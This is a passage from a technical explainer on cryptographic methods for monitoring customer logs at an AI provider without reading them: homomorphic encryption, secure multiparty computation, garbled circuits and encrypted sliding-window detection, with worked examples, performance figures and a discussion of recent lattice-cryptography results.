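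CKKS can use a smooth curve that rises steeply near the threshold and has a lower degree than an exact step. A score close to the threshold may then produce 0.5, which doesn't indicate whether to raise an alarm. A steeper curve narrows this uncertain region but uses more levels, and eventually the server has to bootstrap. TFHE performs the comparison by lookup, but a score up to 100 takes seven bits, so the server may need several lookups or a coarser score. Designers can also calculate the score in CKKS and convert it to TFHE for the comparison.

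It is tempting to skip the comparison, let the key holder decrypt the score and compare it with 20 in the open. This is much cheaper, but it reveals 18 instead of "no alarm". It also trusts whoever chose the weights. A dishonest provider could set them to 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000, so that the same account would score 1,010,304. Anyone who learns that number can read off all four counts. A yes-or-no alarm reveals far less each time, so the expensive step is also the one that protects the log. (With CKKS, releasing decrypted scores has a further danger, because their leftover noise can help an attacker recover the key.)

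Ordinary software can run a quick check on each log and skip a more careful one when nothing looks wrong. A server working on ciphertexts can't see the result of the quick check, so it has to run the careful check on every log, including the vast majority that are harmless.

### Size and speed

Daksha and colleagues write that CKKS typically needs a ring dimension (the number of coefficients in each polynomial) between 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁷ for practical security. At 2¹⁶, or 65,536, a ciphertext with 1,000-bit coefficients takes up 2 × 65,536 × 1,000 bits, or about 16 megabytes. It can hold 32,768 numbers, which would take up about 130 kilobytes as ordinary four-byte values, so a full ciphertext is about 125 times larger than the data in it. If the provider stores only the four counts from the example, the ciphertext is about a million times larger than the data.

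Those long coefficients allow many levels of multiplication. A rule that only scales and adds can use much shorter ones. With a ring dimension of 4,096 and 100-bit coefficients, a ciphertext is about 100 kilobytes. A provider therefore has a strong reason to pack many log entries into one ciphertext and to keep the rule shallow.

The ciphertext's size also means that even an addition takes many steps. Software usually splits a 1,000-bit coefficient into pieces small enough for a processor to handle, such as twenty pieces of 50 bits. Adding two of the large ciphertexts then takes about 2.6 million small additions, or 80 for every number each ciphertext can hold. This is still fast, because the additions are independent and a graphics processor can do thousands at once.

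Multiplying two ciphertexts means multiplying polynomials, which uses the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform. Daksha and colleagues measured how much time each operation took in four programs on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor: bootstrapping, training a simple classifier (logistic regression), a small image-recognition network and a very small language model. The transform and its inverse took 66% of the running time. Another 12.6% was spent on base conversion, which translates coefficients between different sets of pieces during key switching and bootstrapping.

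According to Daksha and colleagues, even simple functions take between 100 and 100,000 times as long on ciphertexts as on plaintext. A calculation that takes a microsecond on plaintext would take between a tenth of a millisecond and a tenth of a second on ciphertexts. The range is wide because the slowdown depends on the number of levels, how full the slots are and whether the server has to bootstrap.

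In 2016, TFHE could perform a bootstrap in under a tenth of a second on one processor core, and later versions are faster. Even at the 2016 speed, one core could perform 864,000 lookups a day, enough to check 288,000 accounts daily if each comparison takes three lookups. Checking after every request would take far more computation, as would any rule that needs thousands of lookups per log. Running a whole language model on ciphertexts is much harder, and Lim and colleagues judge existing systems far from practical.

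Better hardware should help, but AI chips are poorly suited to HE. They increasingly specialise in low-precision arithmetic on small numbers, whereas HE needs exact arithmetic on large ones. Daksha and colleagues propose adding a dedicated unit to a graphics processor, which would increase its chip area by 2.4%. In their simulations, the unit halved bootstrapping time and made complete programs 2.12 times as fast. With that speedup, a rule that runs 10,000 times slower than its plaintext version would still run about 4,700 times slower.

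### How safe is the underlying problem?

This encryption protects a log only if LWE, or in practice Ring-LWE, is as hard to solve as cryptographers think. Nobody has proved that it is. Their confidence comes from years of failed attacks and from proofs that link LWE to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Schemes that publish an encryption of their own secret key for bootstrapping usually need the further assumption that this doesn't help an attacker.

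HE shares these foundations with the encryption that is now replacing older methods across the internet. The US standards agency, NIST, has chosen several "post-quantum" methods that should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rest on Module-LWE, a close relative of Ring-LWE. Ring-LWE uses one large polynomial where Module-LWE uses several smaller ones. Both have algebraic structure that makes them efficient but might also give an attacker something to exploit. Plain LWE, like the example with the secret (3, 7), has no such structure.

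On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, discovered with AI, that does exploit it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had seen only the title when he responded, wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that, if the result was correct, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE could "no longer be considered quantumly hard", while plain LWE had apparently not been broken.

Cryptographers who had seen the work were calmer about its practical effects. Anthropic had briefed several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) two weeks earlier. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack on even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is infeasible. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and some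 of its other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Still, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that the algorithm had lowered Anthropic's "long-term confidence" in two of the standards.

The reassurance about ML-KEM doesn't fully apply to HE, because the attack's advantage over earlier methods grows with the degree of each polynomial (the ring dimension). CIRG notes that ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep this degree at 256 and increase security by using more polynomials. HE usually uses a single polynomial and increases security by raising its degree, which may be 65,536.

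For a fixed number of polynomials, the new attack's running time grows roughly like *n*^(log *n*), where *n* is the degree. If the running time is written as a power of two, raising *n* from 256 to 65,536 while everything else stays the same makes the exponent about four times as large. If the running time were exponential in *n*, the exponent would become 256 times as large. HE designers also use much of the increase in degree to allow a larger modulus rather than to add security, and they choose a degree just high enough to make the known attacks impractical.

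Aaronson later added, in an update that Tsai quotes, that the attack also becomes exponentially slower as the rank (roughly, the number of polynomials) rises. This slowdown protects ML-KEM, which uses two to four polynomials, more than it protects an HE scheme that uses one. None of this shows that HE is broken. The hidden constants may be enormous, the attack needs a large quantum computer, and Ryan stresses that the modulus and the size of the noise also strongly affect whether it succeeds. But CIRG's estimates of the resources the attack needs are for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and someone needs to do the same calculation for HE.

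CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in "slightly subexponential" time. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve. This time bound also describes how running time grows for very large problems, and doesn't by itself endanger any particular HE key.

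On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They didn't name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but they said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers.

This is mildly good news for HE. A fast general method for solving LWE would probably have threatened ML-KEM as well, and the companies say that the standards are unaffected. But they don't mention HE, and a weakness could depend on something that HE has and ML-KEM lacks, such as a very large modulus or a published encryption of the secret key. An HE system also relies on ordinary cryptography, such as the signature that authenticates a customer's public key. An attacker who could forge that signature could substitute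 their own key and read everything the provider encrypted under it.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) recommends choosing parameters large enough to withstand AI-assisted attacks. Shafi Goldwasser won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, and she has a commercial interest in HE as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells HE products. Her advice is sensible, but doubling the ring dimension doubles the size of every ciphertext and slightly more than doubles the work in each transform. It would also add less security against the new quantum attack than designers used to expect. Moving to plain LWE would avoid the suspect structure, but HE would lose much of the efficiency that makes it usable.

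CIRG also suggests combining two methods with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break both. This works well for agreeing on a key but less well for HE, because a server can't compute on a ciphertext inside a second, ordinary layer of encryption. A provider could add that layer while a log is in storage and remove it before each computation, which would at least protect against a thief who copies the disks. Such a thief can keep the copies long after the provider's 30-day deletion date and wait for a better attack.

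## Secure multiparty computation: giving the provider only the alarm

With ordinary homomorphic encryption, a provider that can decrypt the alarm can also decrypt the log. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) avoids this by letting the parties agree in advance on who learns the result. It requires a new kind of trust, because most MPC methods fail if certain parties pool what they know or break the protocol's rules.

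### Secret sharing

Suppose an attacker spreads requests over accounts at three companies, all customers of the same provider. The companies count 7, 5 and 9 suspicious requests from the same internet address. Each count is too low to cause concern, and no company wants to show its count to the others.

Each company splits its count into three numbers, called shares, which add up to the count if the arithmetic wraps round at 100. It picks two shares at random and calculates the third. Then it keeps one share and sends one to each of the other companies.

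| | Company A holds | Company B holds | Company C holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's count (7) | 62 | 81 | 64 |
| Shares of B's count (5) | 17 | 40 | 48 |
| Shares of C's count (9) | 93 | 31 | 85 |
| Total of the column | 72 | 52 | 97 |

The companies announce their column totals, which add up to 221. That wraps round to 21, the sum of the three counts.

Even if B and C compare A's shares, 81 and 64, they learn nothing from them, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 99 and each would give a different count. No amount of computing power changes this. (B and C can still work out A's count by subtracting their own from 21, but that would be true of any method that reveals the total.)

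The parties can add shared numbers, or multiply them by known weights, without communicating until the end, but multiplying two shared numbers requires them to communicate along the way. *Sharing The Secret* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which the parties prepare shares of two random numbers and their product beforehand, such as 11, 8 and 88. To multiply a secret 4 by a secret 3, they reveal only the differences 4 − 11 = −7 and 3 − 8 = −5, which give no information about 4 and 3 as long as 11 and 8 stay secret. They then compute shares of 88 + (−7 × 8) + (−5 × 11) + (−7 × −5), which equals 12.

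Comparing a total with a threshold takes more messages, because the parties first have to convert the shared number into shared bits. They can then reveal only the one-bit result of the comparison, which is the alarm, and keep the total secret.

In the table, recovering a number takes all three of its shares. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme lets a smaller group recover the number. The secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line. It takes two points to determine the line, so any two shares are enough but one is not. Using a curve of higher degree raises the number of shares needed.

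### Splitting the decryption key

Threshold decryption uses secret sharing to split an HE key so that nobody holds the whole key. A server still computes the alarm on the encrypted log without decrypting it.

The example in the previous section used the key (3, 7) and produced an encrypted sum with *a* = (562, 706) and *b* = 135. Suppose the provider holds the key share (640, 215) and the customer holds (363, 792). All arithmetic wraps round at 1,000, so the shares add up to (3, 7). Each party multiplies *a* by its own share, which gives 470 for the provider and 158 for the customer. The customer sends its 158 to the provider, which subtracts both numbers from 135, gets 507 and rounds it to the message, 5.

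Only the provider now knows the result, because it didn't reveal its 470 to the customer. If the result is an alarm, it has reached the right party. The provider still can't decrypt the log without the customer's help.

In practice the customer would add some noise to 158 before sending it, and the rounding would remove that noise. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) calls it "smudging" or "flooding" noise. Without it, each answer would give the provider, which knows *a*, an equation about the customer's key share, and two equations would be enough to solve for the key share in this example.

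Splitting the key needn't reduce accuracy much. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) describes a survival analysis for a type of lymphoma in which every participating site had to contribute to each decryption. The coefficients matched those from a plaintext calculation to within about two trillionths.

A dishonest customer, such as the front company described earlier, could refuse to help, but the provider would notice and could suspend the account. The customer could also send 258 instead of 158, which would lower the decrypted message by one and change an alarm of 1 to 0.

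The provider could give a third key share to an auditor and let any two parties decrypt, so that the provider and auditor could open an alarm without the customer's cooperation. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* (2025) describes how to do this for any chosen number of parties, using a method in which each party splits its own key among the others and adds up the pieces it receives. However, the provider and auditor could also open the log this way. Whatever threshold they set, designers have to choose between giving the customer a veto and trusting the provider and auditor not to collude.

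The survey *Computing Blindfolded on Data Homomorphically Encrypted under Multiple Keys* (2020) describes another way to deliver a result, by converting its ciphertext from the joint key to the recipient's own key. The provider could then decrypt the alarm on its own. However, a general conversion key would convert the encrypted log too, so the provider must not obtain it.

The parties also need a safe way to create the key. In older schemes, a trusted dealer, who could keep a copy, made the whole key and handed out shares. In the lymphoma example, each site generated its own share, so the complete key never existed in one place. *Tulva* (2026), a more recent threshold scheme, still assumes a dealer, although general MPC could in principle replace the dealer.

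### A key for one function

With functional encryption, the provider doesn't need the customer's help each time. An issuer with a master key gives the provider a key that reveals only the output of one function on an encrypted log.

A simplified version can compute the misuse score from the previous section, where the counts were 4, 3, 1 and 1 and the weights were 3, 1, 2 and 1. The customer hides the counts by adding the secret numbers 57, 20, 83 and 41, so the ciphertext is 61, 23, 84 and 42. The issuer applies the weights to the secret numbers and gives the provider the total, 398. The provider applies the same weights to the ciphertext, gets 416, and subtracts 398 to get the score, 18. The provider can't work out the four counts from these numbers.

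These secret numbers are safe to use for only one set of counts. Real schemes let the same function key work on many ciphertexts, and fairly efficient ones exist for weighted sums like this. But they reveal the score, which gives the provider more information than an alarm would, and schemes that can also do the comparison need much more computation. The scheme by Goldwasser and colleagues handles any function by combining HE with garbled circuits. Its basic version is secure only if the issuer gives out a single function key, so a provider that often updates its rule would need to repeat the setup.

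The provider can't be the key issuer, because the issuer can decrypt everything or issue a key for a function that copies the log. If the customer is the issuer, it normally has to know the rule to make the key. Once it has issued the key, the customer can't withhold individual alarms, but it can still encrypt a false log. An independent issuer could keep the rule secret from the customer, but the customer would have to trust it not to collude with the provider.

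### Garbled circuits

Two parties do not need a joint key or an independent issuer if they use garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s. They write the rule as a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and return one. One party then encrypts the circuit and the other evaluates it.

Suppose a provider keeps a secret list of internet addresses linked to past attacks. It wants an alarm if an account sends a burst of near-identical prompts and also uses an address on the list. The customer knows whether there was a burst, and the provider knows whether the address is listed. A single AND gate combines the two bits:

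1. The customer invents two long random strings, called labels, for each wire of the gate. L0 and L1 stand for the customer's bit being 0 or 1, R0 and R1 do the same for the provider's bit, and S0 and S1 for the result.
2. For every combination of inputs, the customer encrypts the correct result label, using the two input labels together as the key.
3. It shuffles the four ciphertexts and sends them to the provider. It also sends the label for its own bit and says which result label means 0 and which means 1.
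4. The provider obtains the label for its own bit through a procedure called oblivious transfer.
5. The provider tries its two labels on all four ciphertexts. Only one opens, and it contains the result.

| Burst? | Listed address? | Labels needed to open the row | Label inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | L0 and R0 | S0 (no alarm) |
| 0 | 1 | L0 and R1 | S0 (no alarm) |
| 1 | 0 | L1 and R0 | S0 (no alarm) |
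| 1 | 1 | L1 and R1 | S1 (alarm) |

The provider can't tell whether the customer sent L0 or L1, since both are random strings. If the address isn't listed, the provider gets S0 and learns nothing about the burst. If it is listed, the alarm reveals whether there was a burst, but this follows from the rule itself.

Oblivious transfer is necessary because the provider must get R0 or R1 without revealing which one it wants. It mustn't get both, because it could then open two rows and see whether the alarm depends on its own bit, which would reveal the customer's bit. In the version that Henzinger and colleagues use, the customer picks a random number and the provider sends back two public keys whose product equals that number. The provider creates one key normally, so it knows the matching private key. It gets the other by dividing the customer's number by the first key, and has no private key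 for it. The customer encrypts R0 under one public key and R1 under the other, and the provider can decrypt only the label it chose. The customer can't tell which key the provider made normally.

In a larger circuit, the label from one gate serves as part of the key to the next. The provider works through the gates one by one, but the customer tells it only what the labels on the last wire mean, so the intermediate results stay hidden. The customer must garble the circuit again for every evaluation, because a provider that collected both labels for a wire could decrypt extra rows.

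The alarm therefore goes straight to the provider. There is no third party that might collude, but the provider depends on the customer to build the circuit correctly.

### One bit per round

Checking a rule that covers a week of activity requires carrying information from one day to the next. The runtime-verification protocols of Henzinger and colleagues adapt garbled circuits to do this. Here the customer is the "system" that holds the data, and the provider is the "monitor" that holds the rule.

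The researchers write the rule as two functions. The next-state function updates a stored state with each round's data, and the alarm function (they call it the "flag") decides whether to raise an alarm. A simple rule might add up flagged requests and raise an alarm when the total reaches 20:

| Day | Flagged requests | Total before | Total after | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
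| 2 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 13 | 21 | 1 |

The provider should see only the last column. The hard part is carrying the total from one day to the next without showing it to the provider.

When both parties know the rule, they can carry the state from one day's round to the next by reusing labels. The provider gets labels for the starting state by oblivious transfer during setup. At the end of each round, it has one label for every bit of the new state but doesn't know which labels mean 0 and which mean 1. The customer builds the next day's circuit to accept those labels as inputs, so the provider can continue from where it stopped. This takes only one message per round, sent by the customer, whereas repeating the oblivious transfer each round would take at least three.

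*Monitoring in the Dark* (2025) also applies garbled circuits to monitoring, but according to Karimi and colleagues, its method requires the parties to fix the length of the record in advance. This is awkward for a customer's log, which has no planned end.

Hiding the rule is harder, because the customer can't garble a circuit without knowing which gates connect to which. Cryptographers call this problem private function evaluation. One party supplies a secret function, the other supplies data, and they compute the result without revealing the function or the data to each other. Henzinger and colleagues build the whole circuit from NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Any rule can be built this way, and because the gates are all the same, only the wiring is secret. The customer still learns the number of gates.

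The provider then helps the customer to make matching labels for wires that the customer doesn't know are connected. In a small example, the arithmetic wraps round at 23:

1. During setup, the provider assigns the number 3 to one gate's output and the secret exponent 4 to the next gate's input. It sends the customer 3 and 3⁴, which wraps round to 12.
2. For each round, the customer picks a secret exponent for the bit 1 and another for the bit 0. If the exponent for 1 is 2, the output label is 3² = 9 and the input label is 12², which wraps round to 6.
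3. When the provider opens the first gate and finds 9, it computes 9⁴, which also wraps round to 6. It now has the label it needs for the next gate.

The customer has handled 3 and 12 without learning that they belong to connected wires. It could easily find out with numbers this small, but the real protocol uses primes hundreds of digits long. Its security depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is roughly that nobody can tell such related numbers from random ones.

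A large quantum computer could break that assumption, which would expose the customer's data as well as the rule. All the labels for 1 in a round come from the same exponent, so a provider that could recognise the exponent could also read the data. The provider could store the messages now and decode them years later.

### How long a round takes

Henzinger and colleagues tested their protocols on a computer with an Intel Core i5-1235U, an ordinary laptop processor. Both parties ran on the same machine, so the results leave out network delays. One rule monitored an office building with ten doors and raised an alarm if employees of type B inside ever outnumbered those of type A. Another monitored 300 software locks and raised an alarm if a program locked or unlocked the same one twice in a row. These are the times for one round with the rule hidden and a security parameter of 1,024:

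| Rule | Gates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose limit | 118 | 0.24 seconds |
| Building access | 7,127 | 18.94 seconds |
| Software locks | 5,700 | 19.96 seconds |

The security parameter is the length of the prime in bits. The paper treats 1,024 as the industrial minimum, but US government standards have long set the minimum at 2,048, and longer primes make the computation much slower. The slowest rounds, with about 42,000 gates, took over half an hour.

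The timings for an open rule appear only in charts, which cover building-access circuits of 7,127 to 42,145 gates and parameters from 1,536 to 4,096. None exceeds 45 seconds. The hidden-rule charts for the same circuits have a scale that runs to 2,500 seconds, even though they stop at a parameter of 3,072. The open protocol is faster because it uses random strings as labels and avoids the exponentiation. It could be faster still if it used other gate types besides NAND, which halved the circuits on average, and shorter labels, since garbled-circuit software commonly uses 128 bits.

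A daily check is practical at these speeds. At 19 seconds each, checking 10,000 accounts would take one such laptop about 53 hours, so three could finish within a day. Running the rule after every request would take far longer, about 220 days on one laptop for a million requests. The daily check would also involve about 100 gigabytes of data for 10,000 accounts, because one round with 7,127 gates comes to roughly 10 megabytes in the prototype's format.

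The time depends mainly on the size of the rule. When the researchers added data from internal doors that the rule ignored, rounds became only slightly slower. A customer could therefore submit a large record without revealing which few fields the provider cares about. Text takes more data, because the customer sends a label for every bit. At 1,024 bits per label, a prompt of 1,000 characters needs about a megabyte of labels, not counting any gates.

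In their follow-up, Karimi and colleagues made monitoring much faster by splitting the monitor across three computers and using secret sharing. Checking the building rule took 0.07 seconds with ten doors and 0.18 seconds with a thousand, and checking 300 locks took 0.43 seconds. The customer still sends one batch of shares per round and doesn't learn the rule, but all three computers know it.

This speed was measured in a setting where any two of the computers could combine their shares and recover the data, although one honest computer is enough according to the paper's abstract. A provider that ran two of them could read the log. The customer would therefore want three independent operators, such as the provider, an auditor and a university, and would have to trust that no two of them collude.

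### When the customer is the suspect

The proofs for all these monitoring protocols assume semi-honest parties. This assumption fits a bank whose employee's login has been stolen, because the bank wants the provider to catch the thief and has no reason to sabotage the circuit. The provider can still keep its rule secret from a curious insider.

It doesn't suit the front company, which could defeat the protocol by altering one gate. The company garbles the circuit, so it can put the "no alarm" label in all four rows of the last gate. The provider then opens a row and finds no alarm, whatever the log contains.

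The provider couldn't notice, because it can't distinguish real gates from fake ones that have the same label in all four rows. Henzinger and colleagues prove this to show that the provider learns only the alarm. The property protects an honest customer's privacy, but it also lets a dishonest customer use the fake gates. The researchers acknowledge that protection against malicious parties may add a lot of overhead, and suggest a compromise with less overhead that catches cheats with some probability in each round.

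Even if the company were forced to garble the right circuit, it could still leave incriminating requests out of the log, because MPC doesn't check that a party's input is true.

The protocol also has the provider answer "proceed" or "terminate" after each round, which would warn a suspect that they had been caught. The answer is optional, so the provider could leave it out and keep monitoring.

When the rule is hidden, the "alarm" could still be one bit copied from the customer's log, as described earlier. The customer would see nothing unusual, because it knows only the size of the circuit. Copying the bit wouldn't break the protocol either, since a semi-honest provider is free to choose its rule.

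## Sliding-window detection on encrypted streams

A conversation log has no set end, so a detector has to keep working as requests arrive. Like the garbled-circuit protocols above, it keeps a state. An update function changes the state after each request, and an alarm function computes a yes or no from it. With homomorphic encryption, the state is one or more ciphertexts and the server updates it alone, so the amount of computation depends on which operations the two functions need.

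### A window of a thousand requests

Suppose a classifier gives every request a risk score from 0 to 15, and the monitoring server receives the scores encrypted. The rule raises an alarm if the last 1,000 scores add up to 6,000 or more. When a request arrives, the server adds its score to the total and subtracts the score that has just left the window:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁₀₀₀

This takes one addition and one subtraction, however long the log is.

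The total can never exceed 1,000 × 15 = 15,000. In BFV and BGV, messages wrap round at a plaintext modulus, which is separate from the much larger ciphertext modulus. A common plaintext modulus is 65,537, partly because it allows up to 32,768 slots in one ciphertext. The total stays well below 65,537, so it won't wrap round.

Subtracting a ciphertext normally adds to the noise, but if the server subtracts the same ciphertext that it added 1,000 requests earlier, the old noise cancels exactly. In the small example with the secret key (3, 7), the encryptions of 2 and 3 had noise of 4 and 3, and their sum had noise of 7. Subtracting the first ciphertext from the sum leaves the second, with its noise of 3. If the server had instead subtracted a new encryption of 2 supplied by the key holder, with noise of −4, the result would still decrypt to 3 but its noise would be 11.

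After a million requests, the encrypted total is therefore exactly the sum of the latest 1,000 ciphertexts, and its noise is at most 1,000 times that of a single new ciphertext. The server never has to bootstrap to keep the total up to date.

A sliding total requires storing every ciphertext until it expires. Each ciphertext is about 100 kilobytes, so a window of 1,000 takes up 100 megabytes per account, or a terabyte for 10,000 accounts. The unencrypted scores would fit in 5 megabytes. Moving the ciphertexts between storage and processor can take longer than computing on them. *Rosemary* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by building an HE processor into the storage drive. The paper reports an average speedup of 185.7 times over existing software on CPUs and GPUs, across several workloads including encrypted database queries. A sliding total would probably gain less,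 since each update fetches only one old ciphertext.

Comparing the total with 6,000 takes the most computation. Since 9,001 different totals raise an alarm, the polynomial for this test has a degree of at least 9,001 and needs at least fourteen layers of multiplication, compared with at least seven for the score in the earlier example. If the server evaluates this polynomial directly, it must store every score in a ciphertext large enough for fourteen layers, which probably means several megabytes instead of 100 kilobytes. The server can avoid this by converting the total to TFHE and comparing it by table lookup.

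The server can avoid most of this work by running the test once every hundred requests. It might miss a total that rises above 6,000 and falls back between two tests, but each request changes the total by at most 15, and no request is more than 50 away from a test, so the total at the nearest test is at most 750 below the peak. Lowering the threshold to 5,250 would therefore catch every crossing, but it would also cause some extra false alarms. If many accounts share a key, the server can also put their totals into the slots of one ciphertext and test them all at once.

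Testing at regular intervals may reveal part of a secret rule. *Leaking Queries On Secure Stream Processing Systems* (2025) demonstrates a side channel in distributed stream-processing systems and evaluates models that predict the size of a query's window. A burst of heavy computation after every hundredth request could give an observer a similar clue.

### Days, hours and fading memories

Many rules cover a time window, such as the last seven days. The server can see when each ciphertext arrived, so it can tell which ones to subtract from the running total. But the number of requests in a week has no fixed limit, so an attacker could send enough to make the total overflow. If an account sends 4,400 requests that each score 15, the total is 66,000, which wraps round to 463 under a plaintext modulus of 65,537 and raises no alarm. To prevent this, the server can use a larger modulus or allow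 at most 4,369 requests per window, which it can count without decrypting anything.

A simpler method uses fixed one-day buckets, with each day's total starting from zero. The server then stores one ciphertext per account and never subtracts. However, if an attacker sends half of a burst just before midnight and half just after, each day's total will include only half of it.

As a compromise, the server can store one subtotal per hour. For a seven-day window, it keeps 168 subtotals, adds the newest to the running total and subtracts the one that has expired. The window moves an hour at a time, the old noise still cancels, and each account needs about 17 megabytes however many requests it sends.

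Buckets also make it easier to fill each ciphertext. *mmFHE* (2026) describes a system that measures a person's vital signs from encrypted radar readings in ten-second windows. Encrypting each frame separately took 800 ciphertexts and 4.3 gigabytes per window. Packing many frames together reduced this to 4 ciphertexts and 22 megabytes. A graphics processor then took 1.21 seconds per window, 434 times as long as the same computation on plaintext. Gesture recognition took 5.76 seconds for a three-second window, so that processor couldn't have kept up with consecutive windows.

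On plaintext, engineers often keep a single running total instead of storing old records. They might multiply the previous total by 0.9 and add the new score, so that older scores gradually count less. HE makes this much less attractive, because every request multiplies the same ciphertext again. In CKKS each multiplication uses up a level, so a ciphertext with twenty levels needs bootstrapping after about twenty requests. BFV and BGV work with integers, so the server would multiply by 9 instead and track an extra factor of ten for each request. With scores up to 15, the total can exceed a plaintext modulus of 65,537 by the fifth request.

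The server can get almost the same answer by keeping the last hundred scores and multiplying each by its own weight. The oldest of these has a weight of about 0.00003, so earlier scores hardly matter. Each score goes through only one multiplication, but the server does a hundred multiplications per request and no longer saves storage.

### Cheap and expensive statistics

| Statistic over the window | Work on ciphertexts | Cost |
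|---|---|---|
| Total, average or weighted score | Additions and scaling by known numbers | Very low |
| Variance | One squaring per score, and one of the total | Low |
| Median | Comparisons to put the scores in order | High |
| Number of different addresses | Equality tests between records | High |
| Nearest neighbours | Distances, then comparisons to find the smallest | Very high |
| "If A, check B; otherwise check C" | Both checks, then a selection | The cost of both checks |

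The statistics that take the least computation on encrypted data are low-degree polynomials. *Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data* (2025) notes that many useful calculations on electricity readings, including linear regression, rely mainly on addition and scaling. Variance needs a larger plaintext modulus than 65,537, because the squares of 1,000 scores can add up to 225,000. The server doesn't have to square the scores itself if it receives each score's square as a second ciphertext.

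The operations that take a lot of computation are those that depend on which of two values is larger or whether they are equal. To check whether a request comes from a new internet address, the server has to compare that address with 999 others, and each comparison takes at least the sixteen squarings described earlier.

*HULK* (2026) examines thirteen programs for databases, healthcare and graph analysis. In the healthcare and graph programs, logical operations on encrypted bits took between 62% and 100% of the running time. The proposed algorithm first replaces some of this logic with addition. It puts one bit in each slot and adds the ciphertexts, so that each slot of the sum holds the number of 1s in that position. A misuse rule could use the same method to check whether a request shows at least two of five warning signs. The server would still have to compare the count with two, but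 because the count ranges from 0 to 5, the comparison needs a polynomial of degree at most 5, which takes three layers of multiplication.

Designers can often reduce the computation a statistic needs by restricting the data. Suppose each risk score is a whole number from 0 to 15, sent as sixteen encrypted numbers with a 1 in the position of the score and 0 elsewhere. The server adds the numbers in each position across the sliding window to get an encrypted count for each score. With 1,000 requests in the window, the median (taken as the 500th-lowest score) is at least 8 exactly when fewer than 500 requests scored 7 or below. The server can check this by adding eight counts and making one comparison, without sorting. This works with sixteen possible scores but would be impractical with a position for every internet address.

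### Rules about order

A total can't show whether a question about a software weakness came before or after a question about remote access. Banno and colleagues handle rules about order with temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "every high reading must be followed by a normal one within 25 minutes". Their software translates each rule into an automaton, a set of states in which the current state and the next input determine the next state.

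A simple automaton could raise an alarm after two risky requests in a row. It starts in a "calm" state. A risky request moves it from calm to "wary", and another moves it from wary to "alarm", where it stays. A harmless request moves it from wary back to calm.

If the requests are encrypted, the server can't tell which state the automaton has reached. It therefore works backwards through the log and calculates, for every state, whether the remaining requests would lead to an alarm. For a harmless request followed by two risky ones, the results are:

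| Point in the log | If calm | If wary | If alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the last request | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Before the third request (risky) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Before the second request (risky) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Before the first request (harmless) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every row after the first is encrypted. To fill in an entry, the server follows the state's two arrows to entries in the row above and uses the encrypted request to select one of them. The automaton starts calm, so the answer is the bottom entry in the "calm" column, a 1.

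These selections are fast, but the method has to process the last request first, and a live log keeps receiving new ones. Banno's team offers two algorithms that process requests in the order they arrive.

Reverse first builds a reversed automaton, which gives the same answer as the original when it reads the log from back to front. Processing its input backwards therefore reads the requests in their original order, but the reversed automaton can have exponentially more states than the original.

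Block keeps the original automaton and divides the log into short blocks. It works backwards within each block, then uses the encrypted state from the end of the previous block to choose the right result. This requires converting the state into another kind of ciphertext, which takes nearly a thousand times as long as one selection.

The researchers tested both on simulated blood glucose readings, using a workstation with 32 processor cores. Each reading had nine encrypted bits:

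| Rule | States | States in mirror image | Reverse, per reading | Block, per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay within a range | 21 | 20 | 0.002 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
| Fall again within 25 minutes of a high reading | 390 | 390 | 0.005 seconds | 0.21 seconds |
| Respect a limit between minutes 100 and 700 | 10,524 | 2,712,974 | 22.2 seconds | 0.18 seconds |

Reverse was about 80 times faster than Block on the smallest automaton, but Block was about 120 times faster on the largest. For another rule, the reversed automaton didn't fit in memory. Neither algorithm needs more memory as the log grows, so the server could run either one indefinitely. The server learns only how much data it has received, and the results go to the client.

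These rules can compare a reading with a fixed number, but they can't easily do arithmetic on several encrypted readings. *Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* adds such arithmetic by combining two schemes, CKKS and TFHE. The server does the arithmetic in CKKS, converts the sign of each result to TFHE, and runs the automaton on the resulting true-or-false values.

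One test rule concerned the safe distance between two cars, which depends on both cars' positions, speeds and accelerations. The system took about half a second to process each observation, mostly for the conversion. Since observations are half a second apart, the warning would arrive about one observation late.

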